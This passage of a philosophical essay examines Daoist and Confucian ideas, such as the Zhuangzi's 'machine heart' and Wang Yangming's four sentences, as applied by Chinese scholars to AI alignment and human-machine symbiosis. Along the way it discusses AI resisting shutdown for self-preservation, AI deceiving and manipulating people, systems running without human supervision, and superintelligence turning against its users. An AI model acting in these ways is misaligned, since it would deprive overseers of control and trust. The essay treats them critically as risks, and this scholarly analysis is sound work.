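D'Ambrosio's article therefore gives good reasons to doubt that anyone can write down human values completely, but it doesn't show that trying to align AI with them is pointless. If values are so hard to put into code, we should be slower to build a machine that would be dangerous without them, and he does advise against rushing to adopt AI.

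### The gardener and the machine heart

Much of this debate draws on a story in chapter 12 of the *Zhuangzi*. Confucius's disciple Zigong meets an old man watering his vegetables with a jar he fills at a well. Zigong tells him about the well-sweep, a pivoted pole with a weight at one end and a bucket at the other, which can water a hundred beds in a day with little effort. The gardener is angry, then laughs. He says that machines lead to machine affairs, and machine affairs lead to machine hearts (*jixin*). He says a machine heart spoils what is pure and plain in a person, so that the spirit becomes unsettled and the Way no longer supports it. He knows about the device but would be ashamed to use it.

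Capra (2026), in *Daoism, Heidegger, and AI*, explains that *ji* originally meant the trigger device of a crossbow or a weaving machine. Once someone sets it off, the mechanism continues without them. In compounds, the word also suggests cunning and plotting, so Capra translates *jixin* as "scheming minds".

The gardener worries about his own heart, and nobody in the story thinks the well-sweep has one, so the story is about what tools do to the people who use them. D'Ambrosio says the gardener fears he will start thinking in terms of how much water he can pump and how much money he can make. D'Ambrosio added the money, since Zigong promises only a lot of watering for little work. Lu Jun (2025), in *Dominating Things Without Being Dominated by Objects*, applies the warning to doctors who follow a diagnostic program against their own judgement, and to people whose picture of the world comes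 from a recommendation system.

All three writers deny that Zhuangzi opposed technology as such, and the story supports them. The gardener's jar and well are also man-made. Zhuangzi doesn't clearly endorse the gardener either. When Zigong tells Confucius about the meeting, Confucius replies that the gardener knows the one but not the two, and orders what is inside him but not what is outside.

The gardener also claims too much when he says that machines must lead to machine hearts. Farmers have used well-sweeps for thousands of years, and most have presumably not become schemers. The weaker claim that relying heavily on a tool may change how people think is plausible and testable. Xie cites a 2025 study by Gerlich as evidence that handing over mental work to AI threatens critical thinking.

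The gardener understands the well-sweep, and if he refuses to use it, only he bears the consequences. Nobody fully understands a large model, and an employee whose company uses one to rate her work can't simply opt out. Refusal would not protect anyone from a superintelligence that other people had built. A well-sweep also moves only when someone pulls it. Once a machine can pursue a task after its user has gone home, we need to know what it is aiming at as well as what it does to the user, and the gardener's advice doesn't cover the machine's aims.

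Lu Jun tries to turn Zhuangzi's outlook into four principles for AI: follow the Way's naturalness, govern by wuwei, treat all things as equal, and value the useless. On this basis, Lu Jun recommends energy-saving algorithms, systems that regulate themselves, audits for bias, and more AI in the arts and mental health. Under the wuwei principle, AI would monitor and correct itself so reliably that it would keep producing good results without real-time human supervision. If the self-correction failed, there might be nobody watching. The gardener would probably have objected to this proposal, because *ji* suggests exactly this kind of mechanism, one that carries on without anyone.

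### Heidegger, and what counts as natural

Capra connects the machine heart with the German philosopher Martin Heidegger. Heidegger thought that modern technology makes everything appear as stock to be used. A forest becomes a supply of timber, and people become human resources. He called this *Gestell*, or "enframing". The danger is that people get used to it and forget that there are other ways to see a forest. His remedy was *Gelassenheit*, or "releasement", which means that we keep using technology but stop treating usefulness as the measure of everything.

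Capra finds a similar freedom in chapter 80 of the *Daodejing*, which describes a small state whose people own boats, carriages and weapons but leave them unused, though they could use them if they had to. On this view, both Heidegger and the Daoists want people to be able to choose not to use a machine.

Capra's test case is *Hypnocracy*, a book about how digital media manipulate our sense of reality. The Italian publisher Tlon published it in January 2025 under the name of Jianwei Xun, a philosopher who doesn't exist. Andrea Colamedici, the head of Tlon, had led a group that produced it with AI as an experiment. Capra accepts that the book manipulated its readers in the way it warned against, but thinks it also freed them, since the scandal made people think critically about AI. That effect came mostly from the disclosure, because without it readers would still believe Jianwei Xun was real.

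Capra also questions whether AI is unnatural. Early Chinese writers imagined self-driving carriages and mechanical birds that spied on enemies, and *Machine Decision Is Not Final* describes the fears that such inventions provoked. In the Daoist book *Liezi*, a craftsman shows King Mu a mechanical performer so lifelike that it winks at the king's concubines. The furious king orders the craftsman and the performer put to death. The terrified craftsman takes the machine apart, revealing only leather, wood, glue and paint. Capra observes that these are natural materials, and so are the silicon and electricity in a computer. He concludes that whether something is natural or artificial depends on one's perspective.

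This is a fair answer to Song's argument that AI should sometimes be suppressed as unnatural. It works less well against the older idea of ziran, which concerns how a thing acts rather than what it is made of. By that standard, a wooden yoke is unnatural because it forces the ox, even though wood is a natural material.

Even in this sense, naturalness is hard to use as a standard. Jiang Li (2025), in *The "Shu" and "Dao" of AI in Healthcare*, warns that excessive medical technology may threaten the natural course of life, and recommends restraint, privacy and humane care. This is sound advice for a doctor about to order another scan for a dying patient who wants to go home. But the same doctor shouldn't let a child's pneumonia take its natural course. We can distinguish these cases by the patient's wishes and chances of recovery, but not by naturalness.

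Wang Qian and Zhang Wei, two philosophers in Dalian, make restraint easier to apply by asking which of the things developers could build they ought to build. They want people to remain useful and to keep their natural instincts. They also propose assessing a project before it begins and pausing regularly to reconsider it. A regulator could carry out these proposals without first deciding what is natural.

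### Cook Ding

Chapter 3 of the *Zhuangzi* offers a happier picture of people and their tools. Cook Ding is cutting up an ox for a lord, and his knife moves as if to music. When the lord praises his skill, the cook says he cares about the Way, which goes beyond skill. At first he saw the whole ox. After three years he no longer did, and now he meets it with his spirit instead of his eyes. He follows the natural lines of the body and guides the blade through the gaps between the joints. An ordinary cook hacks, and needs a new knife every month. Cook Ding has used the same one for nineteen years, on thousands of oxen, and it is still as sharp as if fresh from the grindstone. When he reaches a difficult place, he slows down and barely moves the knife, and the meat falls apart.

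Cook Ding resembles a trained model in some ways. Both improve through a huge number of examples, neither works from a list of rules, and neither can fully explain how they do the job. The comparison shows that fluent skill doesn't require explicit reasoning, so a Daoist can't dismiss machine learning just for lacking it. Some differences that used to look important have also shrunk. For instance, many models now spend longer on harder problems, much as the cook slows down at a tricky joint.

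The comparison starts to fail in a related story from chapter 19 of the *Zhuangzi*, about the woodworker Qing. Before carving a bell stand, Qing fasts until he no longer thinks about payment, praise or even his own body. Only then does he go into the forest to look for the right tree. He does his best work once he has forgotten the reward, whereas developers train many AI systems by rewarding them for good results. Those rewards have shaped what a finished model does, even if it no longer receives them.

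The cook's skill is also part of his life. After hearing him, the lord says that he has learned how to nurture life. Gai's contrast between practising skill and practising the Way applies here, because a lord who bought a butchering machine would get the beef without learning this. Lu Jun avoids this difficulty by comparing good technology to the cook's knife, which has a modest role and leaves the person holding it still needing to learn.

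The main problem with hoping that a wuwei-like AI would be safe is that effortless skill can serve harmful purposes. Cook Ding cuts up an ox without forcing anything, and he respects its structure because that makes it easier to cut. The story shows what effortless skill looks like, but the purpose of that skill comes from somewhere else. An AI with the same skill might find the gaps in a bank's security, or in a lonely person's judgement, and meet just as little resistance.

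### Without Laozi and Zhuangzi

Most of these criticisms still hold under the removal test. Scientists study emergence and unpredictability without mentioning yin and yang. D'Ambrosio's points about biased data come from researchers such as Brayne and Cathy O'Neil. He claims only to take inspiration from Daoism, so he could accept this result.

Wang's criterion loses more without dao. We can still ask whether a technology brings people closer to themselves, to others and to nature, but these aims sometimes conflict, as when a son burns a great deal of fuel to fly home to his mother. Wang treats them as parts of one union with dao, which gives her a reason to think they are ultimately compatible. A reader who doesn't believe in dao has to weigh them against each other.

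The worry about machine hearts also has a modern version. D'Ambrosio cites the philosopher Michael Sandel, who asks whether schools that pay children to read teach them the wrong attitude to books. Sandel's question doesn't depend on Zhuangzi. The gardener goes further than Sandel, because he gives up an easier life and a larger crop to keep his heart plain. Anyone who refuses a machine that works well for this reason must value a plain heart above the harvest, and a farmer with hungry children may not agree.

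## Zeng Yi's symbiotic society: how much of it rests on the classics

Zeng Yi starts from AI, whereas the philosophers discussed so far start from old texts and work towards it. He is a professor at the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, where he heads a laboratory that builds AI modelled on the brain. Responsible AI UK's *Professor Yi Zeng* also lists him as founding dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and a member of the UN's advisory body on AI. He and his colleague Kang Sun ran the surveys on strong AI and on the 2023 pause letter.

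Since 2020 Zeng has described a future society that humans share with intelligent machines, drafted principles for its members, and worked on a technical plan for building the machines. This is the most developed Chinese programme for human–AI symbiosis, so it is a good case for checking how much such a programme relies on the classics.

### Harmony in 2020

In a November 2020 talk, *Building Ethical AI for the Human-AI Symbiotic Society*, Zeng placed the world's visions of AI between two poles, "Human Centric" and "Ecology/Cosmos Centric". He listed "human-centered AI", "trustworthy AI" and several others that Western institutions use, and added "Harmonious AI" and "AI for Optimizing Symbiosis". His slides contain neither the phrase "unity of heaven and humanity" nor any Daoist text, though the cosmic pole sounds like that idea. He traced harmony to Confucian thought of about 500 BCE and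 to the *Book of Documents*, a collection of speeches by early rulers and ministers.

The phrase he took from it, *hezhong gongji*, means working together with one heart, like people crossing a river in the same boat. Zeng rendered it as being on Noah's ark. The chapter he cites contains only the first half of the phrase. In it, the minister Gao Yao urges officials who serve the same ruler to be reverent and of one heart as they carry out the relationships and ranks that heaven has laid down. The boat comes from another book, and it illustrates common interest only because everyone on board drowns if it sinks. A superintelligence might survive a disaster that kills humans, so it might not share their interest in preventing one.

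Zeng put two foreign ideas beside the Confucian one. The Japanese *wa*, as he defined it, is a peaceful conformity in which members of a group put the community before their own interests. This fits poorly with the motto on the same slide, "Be in Harmony, yet be different!", which echoes a line of Confucius. The other idea, Ubuntu, is an African philosophy that he summed up as "I am because we are". A person with Ubuntu doesn't feel threatened that others are "able and good". Of everything on the slide, this African idea comes closest to addressing the problem of living with a more capable being. But it assumes that the others are good, which is what people doubt about a superintelligence.

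The most concrete part of the talk was about food-delivery riders. Chinese platforms used AI to plan deliveries, and when some riders went faster, the system required the same pace from the rest and fined those who fell short. Riders broke traffic rules to keep up and risked their lives. Zeng commented that such systems don't know what it means to kill people. The platforms' managers did know, though, and the riders were still in danger, so a machine that understood death wouldn't have been enough. But the example shows the belief that has driven Zeng's work since then, that present-day AI processes information without understanding it.

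### The 2023 principles

Zeng, Enmeng Lu and Kang Sun drafted the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance's *Principles on Symbiosis for Natural Life and Living AI* in 2023. They expect at least nine forms of life to share the future society. Humans, animals and plants are there already. The six new ones are humans with technological enhancements, digital copies of humans, artificial animals, artificial plants, superintelligence, and artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that reaches the human level in every cognitive function. They regard AGI and superintelligence as alive, but not today's AI.

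Eleven of the principles apply to AGI and superintelligence, six to humans, and five to everyone. None of them mentions a classical text. The empathy principle says that humans should not do to other kinds of life what they would not want done to themselves. This is close to a saying in the *Analects* of Confucius, but many traditions have something like it. Other principles are closer to the laws that the American science fiction writer Isaac Asimov gave his fictional robots in the 1940s. An AGI must not harm humans or stand by while they come to harm, and it must protect its own existence as long as this doesn't endanger others.

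The principle nearest to a cosmology describes AGI and superintelligence as "extensions of natural evolution". The drafters note that the universe and the Earth took billions of years to shape natural intelligence, and conclude only that researchers should take ideas from it when they design AGI. This is a research strategy, and an obvious one for a laboratory that copies the brain. It doesn't depend on any idea of heaven, or on whether AI counts as heaven's work or humanity's.

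Neither coming from evolution nor belonging to the cosmic whole is a reason to expect machines to be friendly, and Zeng doesn't use the claim about evolution to argue that they will be. In later slides, he warns that an AI able to evolve by itself might learn to exploit human limitations, change its goal, or destroy people without their noticing.

He and his co-drafters are less careful about empathy. They reason that a superintelligence will surpass humans in every cognitive function, and so will probably far surpass them in empathy and altruism. Working out what someone feels is a cognitive skill, but altruism is a matter of what one wants, so a system could be much better than any human at recognizing feelings and still have no altruism.

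The *Principles* also argue from example that if humans can't live in harmony with existing life, new and more intelligent life becomes less likely to live in harmony with humans. Zeng usually makes this point with ants. MIRI quotes him as saying in 2024 that a superintelligence will see humans as humans see ants. In a November 2025 lecture, which Yenching Academy's *Global Governance of AI for Sustainable Development and for All* reports, he said that a generative model asked about people and ants lists ways to use ants, as medicine, as an ingredient in jam or as feed. He then asked whether people who fear superintelligence have ever thought of protecting ants.

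Most of them probably haven't, and it is a fair challenge to anyone who thinks that greater intelligence entitles humans to do as they like. But our example helps only if a superintelligence follows it, which is also true of Song's hope that better people would make better training data. By 2025, Zeng and his colleagues also wanted superintelligence to learn human morality while discarding human biases and selfishness. But a system that can choose which human traits to keep might discard our kindness instead.

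### The true person as a model

Zeng finally brings in Daoism in his slides for *From Safety Redlines to Live in Harmony with AGI*, which came after the *Principles*. On a slide whose title describes future AI as a "Beneficial Living Becoming", he places three virtuous figures beside AGI and superintelligence: the Confucian *junzi* (exemplary person), the Daoist *zhenren* (true person) and the Buddha. The slide also has the words "Live in Harmony", so he may mean that AI should become like these figures, or that people should in order to live with AI. Perhaps he means both, since he says elsewhere in the slides that a symbiotic society needs beneficial humans as well as beneficial AI.

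Zeng glosses the *zhenren* as "a man of pure soul" without explaining further. The classic description is in chapter 6 of the *Zhuangzi*, which says that the *zhenren*, or true people, of old didn't resent having little, boast of their successes or lay plans. They could make a mistake without regret and be right without being pleased with themselves. They slept without dreaming and woke without worrying, and they breathed from their heels, while ordinary people breathe from their throats. Water didn't wet them and fire didn't burn them. They knew nothing of loving life or hating death. They didn't use what is human to help heaven along, and neither heaven nor the human defeated the other in them.

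Some of the zhenren's traits would be useful in an AI. An AI that didn't cling to its own existence would not have self-preservation as a reason to resist being switched off by its developers. In this respect the zhenren is a safer model than the 2023 *Principles*, which call for AGI to protect itself. Other traits, such as never making plans, would have to be left out because an assistant needs to plan for tasks like booking a train journey.

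The zhenren's calm about death is more worrying when someone else is dying. Later in chapter 6, a man named Zilai lies gasping while his wife and children weep around him. His friend Zili shoos them away, telling them not to disturb the transformation, then leans on the door and wonders aloud whether Zilai will become a rat's liver or an insect's leg. This is moving between two old friends, and Zilai answers in the same spirit, but the same calm would be alarming in a machine that ran the hospital. The chapter also says that a sage's benefits may reach ten thousand generations without coming from love of people, though some scholars suspect that the passage is a later addition. The zhenren is therefore an odd source for the empathy and altruism that Zeng wants AI to have.

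The three models also conflict, as another scene in the chapter shows. When a man named Zisanghu dies, Confucius sends his disciple Zigong to help with the funeral. Zigong finds two of the dead man's friends singing beside the corpse and asks whether this is proper ritual. They smile at each other and ask what he knows about the meaning of ritual. A junzi would mourn instead, so an engineer who took Zeng's slide as a specification would have to choose which model to follow.

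Evidence would also be a problem. Developers could train a model to speak serenely about being switched off, but they could learn little from that about whether it would let them do it. People who knew a true person had better evidence, because they could watch how he lived for forty years.

### Wang Yangming's four sentences

The classical thinker with the largest part in Zeng's programme is Wang Yangming, the Ming Confucian who felt regret over broken tiles. Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society*, use his "four-sentence teaching" to describe present-day AI. They mention neither tian ren he yi nor Daoism. The four sentences are roughly these:

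1. The mind in itself has neither good nor evil.
2. When intentions stir, there are good and evil.
3. *Liangzhi*, the inborn knowledge of right and wrong, knows good and evil.
4. Doing good and removing evil is *gewu*, which for Wang meant putting things right.

Zeng and colleagues map the first three onto the making of a language model. Before training, a model has neither good nor evil. Training on human data gives it both. Developers then use human feedback to help it know good from evil. People rate the model's answers, and further training favours the kind they rate highly. According to the paper, this feedback fails to give the model that knowledge, because knowing requires understanding and current AI doesn't understand anything.

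The match with the first sentence is poor. According to the philosopher Ye Yun's 2024 study of the line, scholars have mostly taken "neither good nor evil" to mean a supreme good with no evil in it, or a mind that doesn't cling to anything. Ye adds that the mind doesn't display its standards of goodness until something calls for them, and then knows right from wrong spontaneously. On all these readings goodness comes from the mind, whereas an untrained network is a mass of more or less random numbers. For Wang, people start with moral knowledge that bad habits cover up, and moral effort recovers it, but an untrained network has no such knowledge for developers to recover. If anything, Ye's reading fits a trained model better, since what it has learned also stays hidden until a question brings it out.

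According to the *Instructions for Practical Living*, Wang's students argued about the sentence in 1527, just before he left on a military campaign. Wang Ji reasoned that if the mind has neither good nor evil, then intentions, knowledge and things can't have them either. Qian Dehong replied that people have acquired habits, and that without good and evil in their intentions there would be no moral work to do. That night they asked Wang about it at Tianquan Bridge. He told them that both were right, for different people. A few with sharp gifts can awaken to the mind directly, and everyone else has to do good and remove evil, one intention at a time. He warned that such gifts were very rare, and that people who merely imagine the mind in itself end up cultivating an empty stillness.

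Tu argues in *An Inquiry into Wang Yang-ming's Four-Sentence Teaching* that one of Wang's immediate successors interpreted the teaching in a way that comes very close to Zen. So the sentences Zeng uses as a simple diagram of machine training have been in dispute since before Wang died. Zeng and colleagues could answer that they only wanted an illustration, and they do give Wang just a few lines in a long paper. The illustration is vivid, but if that is its only purpose, no part of their case depends on it.

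Wang did hold two views that could have given Zeng more support, one of them about which things have liangzhi. In a re-examination of the concept, Sun Luyi notes that scholars usually attribute liangzhi only to humans. But Wang identified it with heavenly principle, which all things have, so Sun points out that all things should have liangzhi too. Wang told a student that the liangzhi of humans is also that of plants, tiles and stones, because heaven, earth and all things form one body with us. Meng Peiyuan's *Conscience and the Nature* accordingly reads the whole doctrine as a form of the unity of heaven and humanity.

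Zeng could have used this to argue that a machine already shares in moral knowledge (liangzhi). That would be a much bolder claim than anything in the paper, and it wouldn't make anyone safer, because a computer chip would have liangzhi in the same sense as a roof tile, which can still injure people.

The other view is the unity of knowing and acting, which appears in Zeng's slides but not in the 2025 paper. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wang Yangming* explains that it can be interpreted as denying that weakness of will is possible, so that someone who really knows an act is wrong doesn't do it. If the same held for machines, an AI that truly understood good and evil would behave well, and making AI safe would mean getting it to understand them. Zeng often writes as if something like this were true.

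A confidence trickster is a counterexample, because he understands his victims very well and still deceives them. Wang would answer that the trickster doesn't really know that deceit is wrong, or he would stop. That defends the doctrine but makes it useless as a safety test, because developers couldn't tell whether an AI "really knew" until they had seen what it did.

### Where the framework gets its support

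One half of the 2025 framework, which Zeng and colleagues call external oversight, addresses the familiar problem that people can't reliably judge the work of a system much smarter than they are. Automated tests would assess several aspects of a model's values, and tools for looking inside the model would trace a fault to its cause and correct it. Humans would still make the final decision and set red lines that the AI must never cross.

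The other half, intrinsic alignment, is meant to make the AI care. The AI would first develop a sense of self, including the ability to perceive its own body, remember its experiences and recognise the harm it causes. It would then acquire theory of mind (the ability to work out what others think and want), followed by affective empathy (feeling something of what they feel). Zeng and colleagues expect moral intuition to follow, then moral reasoning and spontaneous altruism. They compare this process to bringing up a child and want it done early, while people can still control the AI.

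Zeng and colleagues draw their evidence mainly from biology. They rely on the philosopher Patricia Churchland, who traces morality to the care that mammals give their young. Over the course of evolution, the bond between mother and offspring extended to mates, kin and larger groups. Social animals stay attached to one another because separation and exclusion cause fear and anxiety, while affection and approval feel good. Zeng's laboratory has tried to build some of the components. One of its robot models reproduces the rubber-hand illusion, in which people come to feel that a rubber hand is their own, and others deal with pain, theory of mind and self-recognition in a mirror. In two recent studies, agents put altruism first when it conflicted with their own interests, which Zeng and colleagues call an initial demonstration.

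Removing Wang Yangming from the paper would take away an illustration but leave the whole framework in place. The intrinsic half of that framework gets most of its support from Churchland and the research on empathy.

That support has problems too. Mammalian care is selective, and a lioness devoted to her cubs will kill a zebra foal to feed them. The account of how care spread from mothers to groups also depends on animals needing their group to survive, and a superintelligence may not need one. Zeng and colleagues could reply that designers, unlike evolution, can choose to build an AI that cares about humans from the start. But then the biology shows only that care is possible, not that a machine will develop it.

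They also argue that a machine can think only if it has a sense of self, and they cite Descartes's "I think, therefore I am". But Descartes reasoned in the opposite direction, from the certainty that he was thinking to the conclusion that he existed. He didn't show that a sense of self must come before thought, let alone that engineers should start by building one. A machine with a sense of self might also want to preserve that self.

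Empathy that starts from one's own experience can also go wrong. Zeng and colleagues want machines to follow the golden rule, treating others as they would like to be treated. In a story from the *Zhuangzi* that Zeng doesn't use, a seabird lands outside the capital of Lu, and the marquis is so honoured that he welcomes it in the ancestral temple with wine, meat and court music. The bird is dazed and miserable, eats nothing and dies in three days. The marquis had treated it as he would have liked to be treated. An AI that people can pause and restart without harm might make the same mistake about what it is like for a human to lose consciousness. To avoid this, it would need theory of mind to learn what humans are like.

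The paper acknowledges that an AI with a good theory of mind can deceive and manipulate people, and it cites a study in which language models already induced false beliefs in other agents. It rightly gives this danger as its reason for keeping external oversight even if the intrinsic half succeeds.

### "No guarantee"

The "co" in co-alignment means that humans have to change as well. Zeng and colleagues see no reason for a superintelligence to keep conventional human values, because it would be able and willing to improve on them. They conclude that humans and AI should work out the values of their shared society together. Yet they want a superintelligence that "remains fundamentally human-centric" and puts human interests first in moral dilemmas. Zeng has moved some way from his cosmic view of 2020 towards a human-centred one, perhaps because the latter is easier to defend when the question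 is whether people survive.

Joint revision is hard to distinguish from manipulation. Suppose a superintelligence persuades most people that privacy matters less than they thought. They might have learned from a wiser partner, which would be moral progress, or the AI might have talked them out of a value that stood in its way. They would feel the same in either case. Zeng and colleagues need a way to tell the two apart. But they say that only AI at the level of AGI or above can help design the values, so the negotiations would begin just as people were losing the ability to check the AI's arguments.

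They admit there "would be no guarantee" that AGI and superintelligence will live in harmony with humans. Harmony requires both sides to do their part, so asking humans to change adds a condition that can fail. If each side independently had an 80 percent chance of doing its part, the chance that both would succeed would be 64 percent. In his slides, Zeng says aligning humans with the future will be even harder than aligning AI with humans, because human minds evolve so slowly.

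If both sides succeed, Zeng and colleagues say, a superintelligence would have good reasons to live in harmony with us. But having a good reason to do something doesn't always motivate an agent to do it. In *AI for the good of international peace and security* (2023), his briefing to the UN Security Council, Zeng said that nobody had yet given superintelligence "any practical reasons" to protect humankind, and that it might take decades. In February 2026 he urged developers to slow down, and in April 2026 MIRI quoted him as saying that there is still no scientific evidence or practical way to keep superintelligence safe enough.

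The unity of heaven and humanity would fit best into his programme here, by supplying the missing reason. If a superintelligence felt that it formed one body with all things, as Wang Yangming said people do, it would have a motive to protect us. Wang thought that humans are born with this feeling and only need to recover it, but Zeng would have to build it into a machine, and he turns to neuroscience for a way to do that.

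## Xiang Anling and Shen Yang: adding intelligence to heaven and humanity

Zeng's programme doesn't use the unity of heaven and humanity, but Xiang Anling and Shen Yang, two media scholars in Beijing, put a revised version of it in the title of their paper, *Harmony of Nature, Humanity, and Intelligence in the Co-Evolution of Humans and Machines* (2025). They change *tian ren he yi* to *tian ren zhi yi*, a unity of nature, humanity and intelligence, by replacing *he*, "unite", with *zhi*, "intelligence". The new phrase calls the three one but no longer has a verb for bringing them together.

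### Who gains from whom

Xiang and Shen describe a shift, over four industrial revolutions, from physical to psychological dependence on machines. They think AGI now threatens human subjectivity, meaning people's standing as agents who judge and choose for themselves. They want to preserve this subjectivity while humans and machines continue to benefit each other.

In their view, benefit is what drives humans and machines to evolve together. They draw this idea from ancient Greek philosophy, existentialism, Kant's moral philosophy and Confucianism, and they sort human–machine symbiosis into four types, mostly named after biological ones, according to who gains. With an everyday example for each, the types are:

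- **Commensalism:** only the humans gain. A shopkeeper adds up the day's takings on a pocket calculator.
- **Parasitism:** the machine grows stronger and turns on its users. A video app learns from every hour a teenager watches, and gets better at keeping her awake.
- **Mutualism:** both sides gain. A translator works faster by correcting a program's drafts, and the program improves from her corrections.
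- **Antagonistic symbiosis:** humans and machines develop together in a way that does harm. Job applicants use AI to write more applications, employers use AI to reject them, and good candidates become harder to find.

These types are harder to apply to machines than to animals because a calculator, unlike a flea, has no welfare. When the translation program improves, the translator and the company that sells the program both gain, but it isn't clear that the program does. Xiang and Shen seem to count a machine's improvement as a gain, so today's software can be a parasite or a partner. If only a being with interests can gain, mutualism between humans and machines isn't possible until machines have interests.

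A classification with only two parties also leaves out the machine's owners, who profit from the teenager's sleepless nights. In *Building a New Human–Machine Relationship on Marx's "Machine System"*, Wang Yaqi (2026) includes them by drawing on Marx rather than on the unity of heaven and humanity. Marx saw factory machinery as society's "general intellect" in material form, which raised productivity but also gave capitalists a way to exploit workers. Wang Yaqi applies this to AI and hopes that, once society has guarded against the risks, humans and machines will be integrated and share abilities and even feelings. On this view, the remedy for the video app is to change who controls it or how it makes money, which works only as long as somebody controls the machine.

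### From tool to hostile other

Xiang and Shen expect that control may not last. They describe four stages through which machines could pass, each of which weakens the human-centred order a little more:

1. Machines are subordinate tools made to resemble people.
2. They become equals, or "co-humans".
3. They become "superhumans", which compete with people while the two sides still depend on each other.
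4. They become "alien humans", hostile to the people they once served.

A hospital's diagnostic system might start by sorting X-rays and later discuss difficult cases as a colleague would. It might then outperform the doctors but still need them to examine patients. In the fourth stage, it would pursue its own aims, which would conflict with the hospital's.

Xiang and Shen warn that machines may put their own benefit first once they become self-aware, which could reverse the relation of master and subordinate. But a machine may not need self-awareness to become dangerous. If a system's only goal is to keep a factory running, preventing people from switching it off serves that goal, even if the system has no concept of itself. Self-awareness also doesn't make an agent selfish, since many self-aware people give their money away.

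The larger difficulty is that the partnership depends on benefit. If machines stay with us because they gain from it, they have no reason to stay once they would gain more without us. The *Mencius* opens with a version of this objection. King Hui of Liang asks how Mencius will profit his state, and Mencius replies that there is no need to speak of profit. If the king asks what will profit his state, Mencius says, his ministers will ask what will profit their families. In a state with ten thousand chariots, the man who murders the ruler will be the head of a house with a thousand. He already has a large share, but people who put profit before what is right are never satisfied until they have taken everything.

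Mencius wanted ministers who cared about humaneness and rightness for their own sake. Xiang and Shen need machines with a similar motivation, and the unity of nature, humanity and intelligence would be a natural place to look for it.

### Four measures

They draw four measures from the new unity. The first is to put the process at the centre of the outcome by keeping people deeply involved in what AI does. For example, a student might develop an essay by arguing with a program instead of handing in one that the program wrote. This would help preserve the subjectivity that Xiang and Shen care about, although involvement becomes less meaningful the less the person understands of the machine's work.

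The second measure is to treat anomalies as normal, so that society stays open to innovation while controlling its risks. A hospital that expects errors and investigates each one is safer than one that assumes there won't be any. But people who see the same anomaly often enough may stop worrying about it. Before the shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986, engineers had seen damaged seals on earlier flights, and managers had come to accept the damage.

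The third measure converts one kind of sensation into another, as a device does when it turns a picture into sound for a blind user. Xiang and Shen hope this will produce emotional and spiritual resonance between humans and machines. It could make machines more pleasant to use and help people with disabilities. But a person's feeling of resonance doesn't show that the machine feels anything, and a manipulative machine would also try to produce that feeling.

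The last measure puts equal rights at the centre of inclusive development, to guard against technological hegemony. If this means equal rights among people, it addresses the danger that a few companies or countries will control AI. If machines also have these rights, the measure conflicts with what Xiang and Shen say about the place of humans.

None of the four measures gives a hostile superhuman machine a reason to become less hostile. At most, the first two might help people notice the danger early enough to act.

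### Three terms, one of them primary

Xiang and Shen insist that humans "should always remain the primary entity" in the relationship, however far intelligence advances and even if machines become conscious. This fits poorly with a unity of three terms, in which nature comes first and the phrase itself does not place humanity above intelligence.

They could reply that a unity can have ranks, as in Wang Yangming's account of one body, where people come before animals. That makes the position consistent, but the ranking then comes from a separate judgement about what matters most. Someone could accept the same unity and rank nature or the most intelligent member first.

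Another reply depends on the Chinese word for subjectivity, *zhutixing*, which comes from *zhuti*, a word that can mean either a subject who thinks and acts or the main part of something. If humans only need to remain subjects, they can do so beside other subjects, just as one citizen's freedom doesn't require everyone else to obey. This reading is more attractive, but it doesn't fit everything Xiang and Shen write. They also worry about a reversal of master and subordinate, which assumes that humans should be the masters, and humans don't need to be masters to remain subjects.

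Xiang and Shen's demand is hardest to defend if machines become conscious. They draw partly on Kant for their idea of benefit, and a Kantian would have to ask why a conscious and rational machine should always come second. A Confucian could appeal to graded care, which can justify saving one's own child first but doesn't obviously justify keeping a whole class of conscious beings in permanent service.

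Xiang Jiuyu (2026), of Wuhan University, combines the same two ideas. *Toward a New Form of Spiritual Civilization of Human-Machine Symbiosis* takes *hehe gongsheng*, harmonious symbiosis, as its guiding value and describes humans and machines agreeing, feeling, creating and evaluating together. It also warns that people are becoming dependent on machines, that algorithms dominate communication, and that machines are intervening in how people think. Xiang Jiuyu fears a "reversal of sovereignty" and responds by insisting on human-centred values, better institutions and the training of people's own abilities.

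Sun Kaiqi and Wang Jue fear much the same reversal but draw the opposite conclusion. In *Reconstruction of the AI Governance Paradigm Facing the Dilemma of Reverse Value Alignment*, they describe values flowing from AI to people, first through deception, then as people hand over authority, and finally as a kind of colonization. They partly blame the human-centred outlook and propose a balanced structure with two subjects, humans and AI. They treat symbiosis as a partnership more consistently than Xiang and Shen do. But a machine recognised as a subject can still deceive people, and recognition may make it harder to switch off.

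The removal test shows fairly clearly that Xiang and Shen's article depends little on the unity. Without it, their four types and four stages remain, because they rest on benefit and on guesses about how machines will develop. The measures also remain, as does the demand for human primacy, which is easier to defend without a unity of three terms. The unity does add nature as a third party. Humans and machines could both gain from a data centre that dried up a river, and under a theory about only those two, this would count as mutualism. But as with the argument for green AI, ordinary concern for the river is enough reason to object.

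### Symbiosis by other means

Two other Chinese articles argue for symbiosis without relying on heaven. Xia Yonghong (2025), a philosopher at Beijing Normal University's Zhuhai campus, replaces value alignment with "value symbiosis" in *The Paradigm of Ethical Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. Xia thinks alignment is undesirable because people disagree about values and change them over time, and technically out of reach because machines lack common sense.

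Much of our common sense isn't written down. Few people have read a rule about how far to stand from a stranger in a lift. Xia illustrates the difficulty this poses for robots with a story by the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A robot is sent into a room to fetch a battery that is on a trolley with a time bomb. It wheels out the trolley and the bomb goes off. A second robot, built to work out the consequences of its actions, is still considering how they will affect the room's colour when its bomb explodes. A third runs out of time while sorting relevant consequences from irrelevant ones.

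Xia concludes that a machine needs a vulnerable body to know what matters. Living things have to keep themselves alive, so some things are good or bad for them, and Xia follows the researchers Tom Froese and Tom Ziemke in treating this as the source of all value and meaning. Language models have weakened this part of the argument, because they can now infer many unspoken intentions without a body. Giving a machine such a body would also be risky, because the machine would have to preserve itself, and Xia acknowledges that it might develop values hostile to people.

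Value symbiosis is meant to deal with that danger through two principles. The first is mutual benefit, which Xia bases on ecology. When two species occupy the same niche, competition may wipe out one of them, so Xia argues that designers should give machines a different niche. Machines could prefer dusty deserts, leaving the sunny plains to people, and could carry bricks and sweep floors while people write poems and do philosophy. Each side should also have skills the other needs, with machines processing data and humans generating electricity.

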